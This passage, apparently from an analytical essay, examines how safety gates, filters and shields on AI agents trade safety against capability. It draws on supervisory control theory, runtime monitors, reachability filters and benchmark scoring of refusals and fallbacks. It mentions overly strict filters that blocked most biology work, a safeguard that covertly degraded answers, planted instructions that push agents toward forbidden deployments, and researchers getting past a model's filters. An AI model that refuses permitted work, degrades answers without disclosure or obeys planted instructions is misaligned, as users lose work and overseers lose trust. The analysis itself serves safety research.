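With the publishing step, the only otherwise permitted action that the supervisor blocks is publishing during a freeze. The agent can wait for the freeze to end or abandon the rollout. Without that step, every safe supervisor has to forbid all releases, including the great majority during which no incident would have occurred. This loss of capability comes from the deployment system, and no improvement to the gate can remove it. This is perhaps the most practical result, because the calculation also identifies the uncontrollable completion as the cause.

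The first design gets worse under a more realistic assumption. In the table, the supervisor can prevent the test verdict and the human review, so it avoids useless approvals by preventing the reviewer from approving. If those events are uncontrollable, the deletions spread back through the workflow until only the six states in which the task is already over remain, and no supervisor can be both safe and nonblocking.

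Part of the protection comes from the way Gu and Zhu represent an approval. Many programs record approval as a setting that stays on, so an agent can reuse it. Here an approval is more like a ticket that each deployment uses up:

unused approvals = approvals granted − deployments made

Since the number of tickets can't fall below zero, there can never be more deployments than approvals. This holds even if a malicious document contains persuasive instructions for the agent to deploy, because the rule counts approvals without judging any text.

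A simulation illustrates this, using a script in place of the agent. The script usually proposes the right next step, but sometimes it acts too early or obeys a planted instruction to deploy at once. A simulated classifier that blocked 70% or 90% of planted requests still let through unapproved deployments in about 15% of runs with no planted requests, because it didn't block deployments the script proposed too early. The gate let no unapproved deployments through, and every release eventually finished. That outcome follows directly from the ticket rule, so the simulation is more an illustration than a test, and a real agent might give up after a refusal.

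Gu and Zhu's guarantee applies to their model of the release process, and it holds for a real process only if the model includes everything that matters. Their definition of permissiveness also leaves out the resources each retry uses.

### Sound and transparent monitors

Computer security researchers arrived at a different definition by asking which rules a program's monitor can enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considers monitors that watch each step and end the program when it is about to break a rule. He shows that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that are always broken at a definite moment, after which nothing can undo the violation. For example, "send no messages after reading a file" is a safety property, but "every customer who pays eventually gets the service" is not, because the service might still come no matter how long the customer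 has waited.

There are even safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. One is "no user waits more than ten seconds", because the monitor cannot stop time when the tenth second arrives. Ramadge and Wonham would call the passing of time an uncontrollable event.

Schneider also points out that a monitor with a stricter rule enforces the original rule as well. In the extreme case, it enforces the rule by stopping everything. Safety alone therefore puts no limit on how much harmless work a monitor may destroy. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), add the missing condition. They call a monitor

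- sound if what comes out of it always obeys the rule, and
- transparent if it preserves the meaning of every run that already obeyed the rule.

A gate is sound if it has no misses, and transparent if it makes no false blocks in any run that would have been safe without it. On tasks where the agent would have followed the rules anyway, a transparent gate reduces capability only through its overhead.

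Transparency does little for an agent that makes a single mistake, though. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions and only the 150th is forbidden. Schneider's monitor ends the program there, so the last 50 actions never run. The monitor is still transparent, because the definition applies only to safe runs and this run was not safe. A gate that refused only the 150th action would also be transparent, and it might let the agent finish the task.

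Monitors that can intervene in more ways can enforce more rules. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) had already described monitors that can suppress an action or insert one of their own instead of ending the program. Such a monitor can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives and then sending both.

Holding an action back rarely suits an AI agent, whose actions take effect at once. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates that must decide before each action whether to allow, block or replace it. Such a gate cannot enforce the payment rule. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with a run in which the confirmation would have followed. Holding the payment back could also stall the agent, which often waits for the result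 of one call before it proposes the next.

Ray proves that a gate of this kind can be sound and transparent for exactly those safety properties where it can tell from the actions so far whether the next one breaks the rule. This covers a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, which needs a running total, and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. Letting the gate replace actions as well as block them does not let it enforce any more rules in this way. The theorem assumes that the gate can look up every fact it needs without error, which is doubtful for a rule about emails that contain personal information.

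It also assumes that the gate can refuse every event that matters. This fails for the release agent in the design where a rollout goes live by itself. If the agent starts a rollout and it finishes without an incident, the agent has broken no rule, so a transparent gate would have to let the rollout start. A sound gate has to stop it, because an incident could have happened. No gate can be both sound and transparent in that system, but a maximally permissive one still exists. It allows as much as any safe gate can, though it still blocks many runs that would have turned out well.

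Developers often stack several gates. Schneider notes that monitors running together enforce all of their rules at once, which makes it attractive to write many simple ones. But Ramadge and Wonham show that supervisors may block a task when combined, even if each one alone allows it to finish. For example, if one gate requires tests before the security scan and another requires the scan before the tests, a release could pass either gate alone but not both.

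### The nearest safe action

Blocking an action won't stop a car that is already heading for a wall, so controllers for robots and vehicles usually replace a dangerous action with a safe one. When the actions are chosen by a learned policy, which is a program trained by trial and error, such a controller is called a shield. According to Gu and Zhu, shields either mask unsafe actions, so that the policy cannot choose them, or replace them after the policy has chosen. Suppose a policy would turn left with probability 50%, go straight with 30% and turn right with 20%. If turning left is unsafe, masking it and rescaling the other probabilities gives 60% straight and 40% right.

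Where actions are quantities such as speed or steering angle, "as little as possible" can mean the shortest distance from what the agent proposed. Control barrier functions are the standard tool for this. An engineer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and at each step the controller solves

minimize (action − proposed action)²

subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − k) × h(current state)

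where k is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how quickly the system may use up its safety margin. If the proposed action meets the condition, the answer is the proposed action itself. If h starts out positive, then after n steps it is at least (1 − k)ⁿ times its starting value, so for any k below 1 it never reaches zero.

Suppose a cart that can change speed instantly is 10 metres from a wall, with h as the distance to the wall and k = 0.5. The cart may use up at most half of the remaining distance each second. If the agent proposes 3 metres per second, the controller changes nothing. If it proposes 8, the controller lowers the speed to 5, the nearest permitted value.

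The guarantee holds only if there is always an action that satisfies the condition, and this depends on choosing h well. A real car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If h is the distance to the wall, it is still positive at 30 metres, even though the crash is unavoidable. A better h subtracts the braking distance, which gives −10 at that point.

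The method also needs a way to measure distance between actions. Speeds have a natural measure of distance, but it is much less clear whether archiving a file or asking the user is closer to deleting it.

### Waiting until safety is at stake

Reachability analysis works out which states are still recoverable, so nobody has to guess a good h. For each state, it asks how close the system will come to failure if the controller does everything it can to avoid it:

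value = the largest, over all policies, of the smallest future safety margin

The margin might be the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in a collision. If the value is negative, failure is unavoidable. A reachability filter allows the agent's proposed action if it leads to a state with a positive value, and otherwise switches to a fallback policy that steers away from danger. The fallback policy is a way of acting, not a weaker model that takes over a request. Engineers call the ideal version of the filter least restrictive because it intervenes only when safety would otherwise become unattainable.

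The cart shows how this differs from choosing the nearest safe action. Suppose its top speed is 8 metres per second in either direction and the agent always proposes full speed towards the wall. The barrier controller reduces the speed from 8 to 5 in the first second and to 2.5 in the next. The reachability filter does nothing in the first second, since the cart can still stop at 2 metres. In the next second it reverses the cart at full speed, because that action leaves the largest margin. Over the two seconds, the barrier controller interferes twice, by 3 and 5.5 metres per second, and the reachability filter once, by 16. Which one interferes less depends on whether one counts the interventions or measures their size.

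Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built reachability filters for language-model agents. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small Llama model with 1 billion weights that reads a text description of the situation. They trained it in simulators by reinforcement learning, with this target for the value of an action:

value = (1 − g) × margin + g × min(margin, best value available next)

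Here g is a number just below 1 (they used 0.99), and the margin is the one after the action. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a long stretch of good driving could make up for a crash. Taking the minimum prevents this because the value then depends on the worst moment.

In the main task, a car moves at constant speed past two obstacles, and at each step the model chooses to steer left, right or straight. The team compared ReGuard with larger models simply asked to act as safety filters, and with a near-ideal filter that had direct access to the car's position. The table gives percentages. False blocks are safe actions that the filter judged unsafe, and misses are actions it judged safe although its own fallback could not have recovered from them.

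| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed | False blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ideal filter | 85.2 | 13.2 | 0 | 0 |
| ReGuard | 77.3 | 18.8 | 1 | 44 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5 | 59.4 | 94 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8 | 76.8 | 3 | 95 |

GPT-5 labeled nearly everything unsafe, and the large Llama model labeled nearly everything safe. ReGuard came close to the near-ideal filter in driving and almost never blocked a safe action, but it overestimated its ability to recover. The first two columns measure how well each guardrail drove by itself, so they do not show how much it would interfere with a capable agent.

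A second experiment used ReGuard to protect three open Llama models while they drove. It had the highest success rate with all three, although the team had trained it only once. The main comparison was a conventional filter, modeled on Meta's LlamaGuard, that stops when it detects danger. That filter had the fewest failures, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash, and the cars it protected reached the goal no more often than unprotected ones. Adding a fallback policy that drove well by itself (81.9% success) barely helped. The filter had learned to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, and by the time it detected danger, the fallback could no longer prevent the crash.

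These gains are not clear evidence of minimal intervention. In the driving tasks, Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard to reach the goal as well as to avoid obstacles, so when it takes over from a weak driver, it does part of the driver's job. Training it to reach the goal resembles the nonblocking condition in supervisory control, but it also means that a higher success rate may reflect better driving more than less interference.

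In a shopping task, the guardrail had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, the same as GPT-4o, compared with five for an untrained Llama model of the same size. A cart counted as a success if its total was low enough, even if the guardrail had removed the one thing the user needed, so the test doesn't measure useful performance.

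In the last task, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver, another Llama model. Pandya and colleagues supplied the correct steering action, so the task tested whether ReGuard could persuade the driver to take it. With advice, the driver reached the goal in 64.2% of runs, up from 44.9% alone, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a stubborn driver that heeded only urgent warnings, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard intervened in 62% of steps with the first driver and 72% with the second. A least restrictive filter can still intervene often if the agent it protects keeps heading toward failure.

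Pandya and colleagues state that they have no formal guarantee of safety. The definition of the ideal filter is exact, but ReGuard only approximates it, and its 44% miss rate is a measure of the gap.

### The smallest change in what a model writes

A language model does not propose a single action. It assigns a probability to every possible output and picks one at random, so a safety layer changes a whole set of probabilities. A common measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(x) is the original probability of output x and q(x) the new one, then

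KL(q, p) = sum over all x of q(x) × log(q(x) / p(x))

It is zero when nothing changes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the new model must never produce an unsafe output, and let s be the probability that the original model's output is safe. One candidate is to condition on safety, which means setting the probability of every unsafe output to zero and dividing the others by s so that they add up to 1:

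c(x) = p(x) / s for safe x

To see that nothing does better, take any q that produces only safe outputs. For those outputs p(x) = s × c(x), and substituting this into the definition gives

KL(q, p) = KL(q, c) − log s

The first term is never negative and is zero only when q equals c. The smallest change that removes every unsafe output is therefore −log s, and only conditioning achieves it. This minimum is 0.105 nats if 90% of the original outputs are safe and 4.6 nats if only 1% are. If every output is already safe, the minimum is zero, as it would be for a transparent gate.

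Masking the left turn in the earlier driving example was conditioning of this kind. For text, the simplest method is to write drafts until one is safe. This takes 1/s drafts on average, which is about 1.1 when s is 0.9 and 100 when s is 0.01.

Replacing unsafe outputs with refusals changes the model more than conditioning does, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose the model gives a safe answer 89.9% of the time, an unsafe one 10% of the time and a refusal 0.1% of the time. Turning all the unsafe answers into refusals raises the refusal rate from 0.1% to 10.1%, a change of 0.47 nats, compared with 0.105 for conditioning. Both methods alter the same 10% of outputs, but the divergence is larger for replacement because refusals go from rare to common.

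Pandya and colleagues use a softer version of this method when ReGuard writes advice. They multiply the original model's probability for each word by exp(38 × safety value) and rescale. If one word's safety value is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises about 45-fold. The text stays fluent, but the method never reduces a word's probability to zero for being unsafe, so unsafe advice remains possible.

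KL divergence and permissiveness can also favor opposite rules. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space. Half the time it opens the downloads folder, where everything it does is safe. Otherwise it opens the system folder, where it finds a harmless old log 1% of the time and proposes to delete an essential file the other 99%. The table compares three rules that all prevent that deletion.

| Rule | Safe outcomes ruled out | Share of runs changed | KL divergence (nats) |
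|---|---|---|---|
| Block the bad deletion and let the agent choose again in the same folder | None | 49.5% | 2.30 |
| Never open the system folder | Deleting the old log | 50.0% | 0.69 |
| Condition the whole run on safety | None | 49.5% | 0.68 |

The first rule is the maximally permissive gate. It lets the agent open the system folder, since doing so is harmless, and then forces it to take an action there that it would almost never have chosen. Conditioning sends the agent to the downloads folder 99% of the time, but requires knowing in advance how each first step is likely to end. A flat ban on the system folder doesn't require this knowledge. The ban is neither transparent nor maximally permissive, because it forbids a harmless action, but it changes the agent's behavior less than a third as much as the maximally permissive gate, which forbids only the bad deletion.

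## What to compare a safeguarded model with, and how to score its refusals

An engineer can measure how much a gate reduces an agent's performance by switching the gate off and running the same agent again. Safety training can't be switched off, so researchers need a second model that stands in for the first without that training. Their choice of second model can determine whether they find a loss or a gain in performance. Filters are easy to switch off, but when a filter blocks a test question, the tester has to decide how to score a question that the model never answered.

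### Choosing a baseline

A hypothetical model scores 60% on a set of harmless tasks after pretraining, when it can only continue text. Helpfulness training raises the score to 80%, training to refuse harmful requests lowers it to 78%, and a filter lowers it to 75%. How much the safety measures appear to reduce performance depends on which earlier score one compares the final score with.

| Baseline | Score | Apparent cost | What the difference includes |
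|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 60 | −15 | Helpfulness training, safety training and the filter |
| Model trained only to be helpful | 80 | 5 | Safety training and the filter |
| Same weights without the filter | 78 | 3 | The filter |

The pretrained model is a poor baseline because helpfulness training also changes performance. That training can hide a loss caused by safety training, as it may have in Bai and colleagues' large models, or cause a loss that is wrongly attributed to safety training, as it probably did in InstructGPT.

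A model trained only to be helpful is the right baseline for measuring the alignment tax, and large developers have such models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a "helpful-only" version, which the company used for much of its weapons testing because refusals would hide how much the model could help an attacker. Anthropic did not directly compare this version with the finished model, though it expects the two to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities. The helpful-only version was also an earlier snapshot, so a comparison would have included whatever the model learned in between. It also retained some caution, and considered refusing or did worse than it could have on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks.

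These problems seem fixable. Anthropic already gives some outside testers versions of its models with and without harmlessness training. If it ran ordinary mathematics and programming tests on two such versions from the same point in training, it would directly measure the alignment tax in a leading model.

Comparing a finished model with and without its filter isolates the filter's effect exactly. The comparison can't measure any loss of ability from safety training, because both versions share that loss.

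### One model with and without its filters

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released together on June 9, 2026, allow an unusually clean comparison of this last kind because they share weights. Fable's filters screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. At launch, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but acknowledged that the filters were "still stricter than would be ideal" because it had put a safe and early release ahead of precision. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8.

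Anthropic ran the benchmarks in the system card on Mythos without safeguards and on Fable with them. The card's summary gives scores for both models on four tests.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder fixes) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
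| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

The filters cost half a point or less on the first three tests and 3.7 points on Terminal-Bench, where 20.9% of Fable's attempts hit a filter and Opus took over for the rest of the task. Suppose those attempts were a random sample, and Opus did as well on them as it does on the whole test. Fable would then have scored

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9

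which is a loss of only 1.1 points. The real loss was more than three times as large. Perhaps the filters react most to tasks where the stronger model has the biggest lead, or perhaps Opus does worse when it inherits a half-finished job than when it starts one. Some of the difference may be luck, since the test has only 89 distinct tasks. Either way, a fallback rate of about a fifth wiped out 70% of Mythos's lead over Opus, so a fallback rate alone is a poor guide to how much performance users lose.

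All four tests involve programming or using a computer, which leaves out the field where Fable fell back most. On the hard questions of BioMysteryBench, a biology test, the summary lists 46.1% for Mythos and 40% for Opus, with no score for Fable. If every question fell back, Fable would do about as well as Opus, so the filter would lower its score by roughly 6 points. If the filter refused every question outright, Fable would lose all 46 points. The loss from a fallback depends on the gap between the two models, so it will grow if Anthropic's best model pulls further ahead of the next best.

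Anthropic also gives no separate Fable score for ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity filter blocks that kind of work. Mythos scored 84–93% and Opus 79–88%. Leaving out the tasks a filter blocks is understandable, but it makes the filtered model look closer in performance to the unfiltered one than it is.

Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had intentionally launched Fable with filters that blocked almost all biology queries, and argued that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Compared with having no Fable, a biologist who gets an answer from Opus is no worse off, and a programmer has a better model. This is a reasonable defense of the launch, but it doesn't measure how much useful performance the filters take away, because by that standard no filter on a new model would take away any.

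### A moving target

Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards several times in its first three months, so each measurement applies only to the version on sale at the time. One safeguard, aimed at people building rival frontier models, was at first invisible to users. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a company statement that this safeguard would make Fable less effective at such work by methods such as modifying the prompt, without telling the user or switching models. Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback within 48 hours. An invisible safeguard is especially hard to measure because it produces no refusals to count. A tester would see only worse answers and might conclude that the model had lost the ability.

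On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's filters. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and brought Fable back on July 1 with a stricter cybersecurity filter. Anthropic warned that the new filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* measured the difference on APEX-SWE, the evaluation company's software engineering test. Fable's overall score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Its score fell only from 61.3% to 59.3% on tasks that connect pieces of software, but from 69.7% to 50.3% on tasks that diagnose faults from a running system's records. Mercor had announced the original result in June in *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). After the change, Fable led Opus 4.8 by 9.5 points.

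Mercor's baseline was Fable with its June filters, so the 10 points are the additional performance lost when the filters were tightened once. The total loss compared with an unfiltered model could be larger, since the June filters may already have lowered the score.

The August update, by contrast, cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

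### Sessions, tasks and tokens

Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% is a share of sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, tested Fable 5 before its release and recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and 2% on GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis built from real-world work tasks. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens. The change from 8% to 4% doesn't show that the filters became less strict, because the first figure is a share of tasks and the second is a share of output tokens.

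The share of sessions affected by fallbacks can differ widely from the share of requests affected. Suppose 95 of 100 sessions are short chats of four requests each, with no fallbacks, and the other five are projects of 40 requests each. If one request in each project falls back to the weaker model, fallbacks affect 5% of sessions but only 0.9% of requests. If the second half of each project runs on the weaker model, fallbacks still affect 5% of sessions, but 17% of requests.

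Users could plausibly spend long stretches on the weaker model, since a conversation in Anthropic's apps stays there until the user switches back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which covers Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, adds that switching back may trigger the filter again because the flagged request is still in the conversation. Users also have the most to lose on long projects. Anthropic said at launch that Fable's lead over its other models grew with the length and complexity of the task.

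A session rate also doesn't measure how many people encounter the filter. If everyone has 20 sessions and each session has an independent 5% chance of a fallback, 64% of people will get at least one. If the same fallbacks are concentrated in as few people as possible, 5% of people will get one in every session and the rest will get none. Anthropic estimated that its short-lived invisible safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations send an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their traffic.

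The 85% cut in biology fallbacks should be interpreted with the same care, because it could have happened without any improvement for professional researchers. Suppose researchers accounted for 10% of the original fallbacks. If the update removed none of theirs and 94% of everyone else's, the total would still fall by about 85%.

Refusal rates also depend on the harness, the program that runs an agent's model in a loop and supplies its tools. On a biology test called SpatialBench-Verified, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi but 16.8% in Claude Code, so the model has no single refusal rate on biology. With Opus 5 the pattern was mostly the reverse. The filters check everything the model reads, so a harness that adds different instructions or files to the same task might change the outcome.

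### What a refusal should score

Testers have counted Fable's refusals as failures, scored the fallback model's answer instead, or left those tasks out. The appropriate method depends on how people use the model. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker fallback model answers automatically, so scoring its answer reflects what users get. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback, so counting refusals as failures reflects the experience of those without one.

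Vals AI, another testing company, ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as its fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) notes that the fallback mainly affected four tests, including GPQA Diamond. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, counting refusals as failures cut Fable's GPQA score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved it from second place to 94th, but lowered its score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

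Neither change measures how much the filters reduce capability, because neither score comes from an unfiltered model. Mythos scored 94.1% on GPQA in Anthropic's own tests. If the two companies' results are comparable, the filters lower the score on these questions by about 1 point for an app user and about 39 points for a developer without a fallback. People can therefore cite the same test to argue that Fable's safeguards barely affected its usefulness for science or that they ruined it.

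In September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave enough detail to work out all three scores. 23 of 267 tasks needed a fallback on Terminal-Bench, and 195 of 262 did on SRE Bench. The last column is calculated from those counts.

| Test | Fallback tasks count as failures | Fallback answers count | Fallback tasks left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 79.0% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 10.7% | 22.9% | 41.8% |

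On SRE Bench, Fable solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 41.8%. With help from a fallback, it solved 32 of the other 195, or 16.4%. Leaving those 195 out assumes that an unfiltered Fable would have done as well on them as on the rest. In that case, the fallback lowered the overall score by about 19 points. But the flagged tasks may have been harder. If an unfiltered Fable would have solved only the same 32, the fallback didn't lower the score at all. To find out, someone would have to run the unfiltered model, Mythos, on those tasks, and Anthropic hasn't released it to the public.

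Leaving out refused tasks can even change which model looks better. Tessl, which sells tools for software agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both completed, and Fable led by 92.9 to 92.0. Tessl had excluded 26 tasks that Fable refused and Opus completed. If each refusal scores zero, Fable's average over all 943 tasks falls to 90.3. Opus would then lead by 1.7 points, assuming it did about as well on those 26 tasks as on the others. Tessl discloses the exclusion and rightly treats it as one of the most revealing parts of the comparison.

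Scores that blend two models are also easy to misread. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long professional tasks, such as parsing financial filings or animating a figure. Fable 5 running in Claude Code fully completed 22.0% of them, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Claude Code automatically falls back from Fable to Opus, so Fable's 22.0% includes some of Opus's work.

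*Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a breakdown in which Fable refused about 35% of the tasks, with a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks it did alone and 17.6% on those where Opus took over. These figures don't fit together:

0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0

To get 22.0%, about 15% of tasks would need to have had a fallback. The 35% may count something else, so the overall pass rate that Sun, Han and colleagues report is safer to use. Even a consistent breakdown would not measure how much the filter lowers performance, because the two pass rates come from different tasks. Many of the flagged tasks were scientific and may have been harder for any model.

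### Losses too small to detect

Mercor also tested the stricter July filter on APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in law, banking and consulting. Fable's score fell from 43.6% to 43.3%. Mercor calls this "statistically flat" and concludes that the new filter doesn't reduce performance on such work. That is plausible, since few legal tasks resemble hacking. But when a difference is within the margin of error, the data may be as consistent with a loss that matters as with no loss.

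To show that a filter barely reduces a model's performance, a developer must decide before the test how large a loss would matter, and then rule out a loss that large. Suppose the limit is one point. The table gives three hypothetical results, each with its 95% confidence interval, the range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well.

| Measured change | Confidence interval | Significant loss? | Loss of a point or more ruled out? |
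|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −2.3 to +1.7 | No | No |
| −0.1 | −0.8 to +0.6 | No | Yes |
| −0.4 | −0.7 to −0.1 | Yes | Yes |

Only the last result is a statistically significant loss, but it is much better evidence than the first that the loss in performance is small. A developer who reports "no significant difference" from a small test may have the first kind of result, which becomes more likely as the test gets smaller.

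Detecting a one-point drop takes a surprisingly large test. Suppose a tester gives the same tasks to a model with and without a safety layer, and the two versions disagree on 5% of them. A one-point drop then means that only the unprotected version solves 3% of the tasks and only the protected version solves 2%. With 3,900 tasks, that is 117 against 78, a difference of 39. The two versions disagree on 195 tasks in all, and chance typically shifts the difference by about the square root of that number, or 14. For a result to be significant at the usual 5% level, the difference must exceed 1.96 times this amount. For an 80% chance of getting there (statisticians call this 80% power), the expected difference has to be 0.84 times the amount higher still, or 2.8 times in total. Since 39 is about 2.8 times 14, about 3,900 tasks are just enough. In general,

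tasks needed ≈ 2.8² × share of disagreements ÷ drop²

If the tester gives each version a different set of tasks, some of the difference will come from one set being easier. With both versions at about 80% accuracy, each then needs

2.8² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 25,000 tasks

Testing both versions on the same tasks therefore greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. The reduction is smaller for agents, which often fail a task on one run and solve it on the next. If the two versions disagree on 20% of tasks, detecting a one-point drop takes about 15,700 tasks.

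Most of the tests in this debate are far smaller. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions and SWE-bench Verified has 500. If the two versions' results differ on 5% of 500 tasks, a drop must be at least 2.8 points for a single run of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Repeated runs reduce the random variation in each score but don't add new kinds of task. The two-point gap between Fable and GPT-5.5 in *Agents' Last Exam* equals about three of its 152 public tasks.

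Larger tests are expensive. Fable's runs in *Agents' Last Exam* cost about $15 per task, so running 3,900 such tasks with and without a filter would cost around $117,000. Anthropic can afford this, but most academic groups cannot.

Filters allow a shortcut. A filter that doesn't intervene can't change the result, so a tester can run the protected model on everything and then rerun only the flagged tasks without the filter:

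average loss = share of tasks flagged × loss on flagged tasks

If a filter flags 5% of tasks and lowers the score on those by 20 points, the average score across all tasks falls by one point. If the versions with and without the filter disagree on 40% of the flagged tasks, the tester needs about 80 flagged tasks to detect the drop, which means starting with about 1,600 tasks. Safety training can change any answer, so the tester can't limit the comparison to flagged tasks. A claim that safety training lowers the average score by less than one point therefore needs much more evidence than the same claim about a filter.

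### When weakness looks like safety

Safety tests can go wrong in the opposite way. A model that isn't capable enough to help with an attack will produce few harmful answers, even if it has never learned to refuse. For any set of dangerous requests,

harmful answers = share attempted × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a model attempts 60% of harmful requests and half of its attempts would help the requester, so 30% of its answers are harmful. One kind of safety training halves the number of attempts, which lowers the rate to 15%. Another doesn't change how often the model attempts the requests but damages its abilities so that only a quarter of its attempts would help, which also lowers the rate to 15%. The two models get the same safety score, but the second refuses no more often than before and has probably become worse at legitimate work as well.

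In Huang and colleagues' experiment, one model gave a harmless answer only because it wrongly concluded that Spanish has no "f word". Retraining can also make a model respond to dangerous prompts with incoherent text, which automated judges don't rate reliably. One judge may rate it as safe and another as harmful, so the choice of judge or test can determine whether the retraining seems to have made the model safer.

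Researchers can avoid mistaking lost ability for safety by counting refusals, incoherent answers and harmful answers separately, and by testing the model on harmless tasks that need the same skills. If the model's success rate on the chemistry questions it attempts halves for both harmless and harmful questions, the apparent gain in safety is mostly lost ability.

Refusals can also make a dangerous model look weak. Fable made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking when its filters were set to block requests outright. Yet it has the same weights as Mythos, which Anthropic describes as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world. Anyone who read Fable's scores as a measure of ability would badly underestimate what an attacker could do after getting past the filters.

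Developers sometimes choose a weaker fallback model on purpose. Anthropic sends flagged biology requests to an Opus model because it can offer less help with a weapon. This protection is harder to undo than a refusal, because an attacker who talks a model out of refusing gets its full ability, while an attacker who gets an answer from the fallback is still limited by what the fallback can do. But legitimate biologists are limited in the same way, so the fields where the fallback protects most are also those where it most reduces the help they get.

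## Whether the least restrictive rule is also the least disruptive

When a gate blocks an action, the agent usually tries something else, which takes another run of the model. A rule that forbids very little can therefore waste a lot of work if it lets the agent reach a point where it repeatedly attempts the one action the rule forbids. A stricter rule that keeps the agent away from that point may block fewer actions in total.

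### What each retry costs

In standard supervisory control, forbidding an event prevents it and uses no resources. Gu and Zhu instead account for the model calls that refusals use. In what they call the replanning closed loop, the agent makes a proposal and the gate either carries it out or refuses it. A refusal uses one model call and leaves everything else unchanged, and the agent then makes another proposal, until the task ends. The least intrusive rule is the safe rule with the lowest expected total of either model calls or refusals.

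In their example, an agent can go straight to a goal or first enter a side room. Entering the room is harmless in itself, but inside, the agent can either leave for the goal or take a forbidden step. Suppose the agent proposes entering the room with probability 0.2 and, once inside, proposes the forbidden step with probability 0.9.

The maximally permissive rule, which refuses only what every safe rule must refuse, lets the agent enter and blocks only the forbidden step. An attempt that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p tries on average, so getting out of the room takes 1/0.1 = 10 calls. Every run needs one call at the start, and a fifth of runs need ten more:

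1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 calls

A stricter rule also refuses entry to the room. The agent then stays at the start until it proposes going straight to the goal, which it does 80% of the time:

1 / 0.8 = 1.25 calls

Both rules are safe and let every run finish, but the stricter one needs fewer than half as many calls. Counting only refusals, the permissive rule averages 1.8 and the stricter one 0.25. The gap has no upper limit. If the agent proposes the forbidden step 99% of the time, the permissive rule needs 21 calls, while the stricter one still needs 1.25. Gu and Zhu suggest that an instruction planted in a document could make an agent this persistent.

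Ranking these two rules by false-block rate puts them in the wrong order. The permissive rule never stops a harmless action, so it has no false blocks. Every refusal under the stricter rule is a false block, because entering the room is harmless.

The stricter rule isn't always less disruptive. For example, an agent that proposes the room 90% of the time but the forbidden step only 20% of the time needs about 2.1 calls under the permissive rule and 10 under the stricter one.

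Extra calls can also make tasks fail, because real systems limit retries. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three denials in a row, according to Anthropic. With the original probabilities, the permissive rule would reach that limit in 0.2 × 0.9³ = 14.6% of runs, and the stricter rule in 0.2³ = 0.8%.

### When to refuse a safe action

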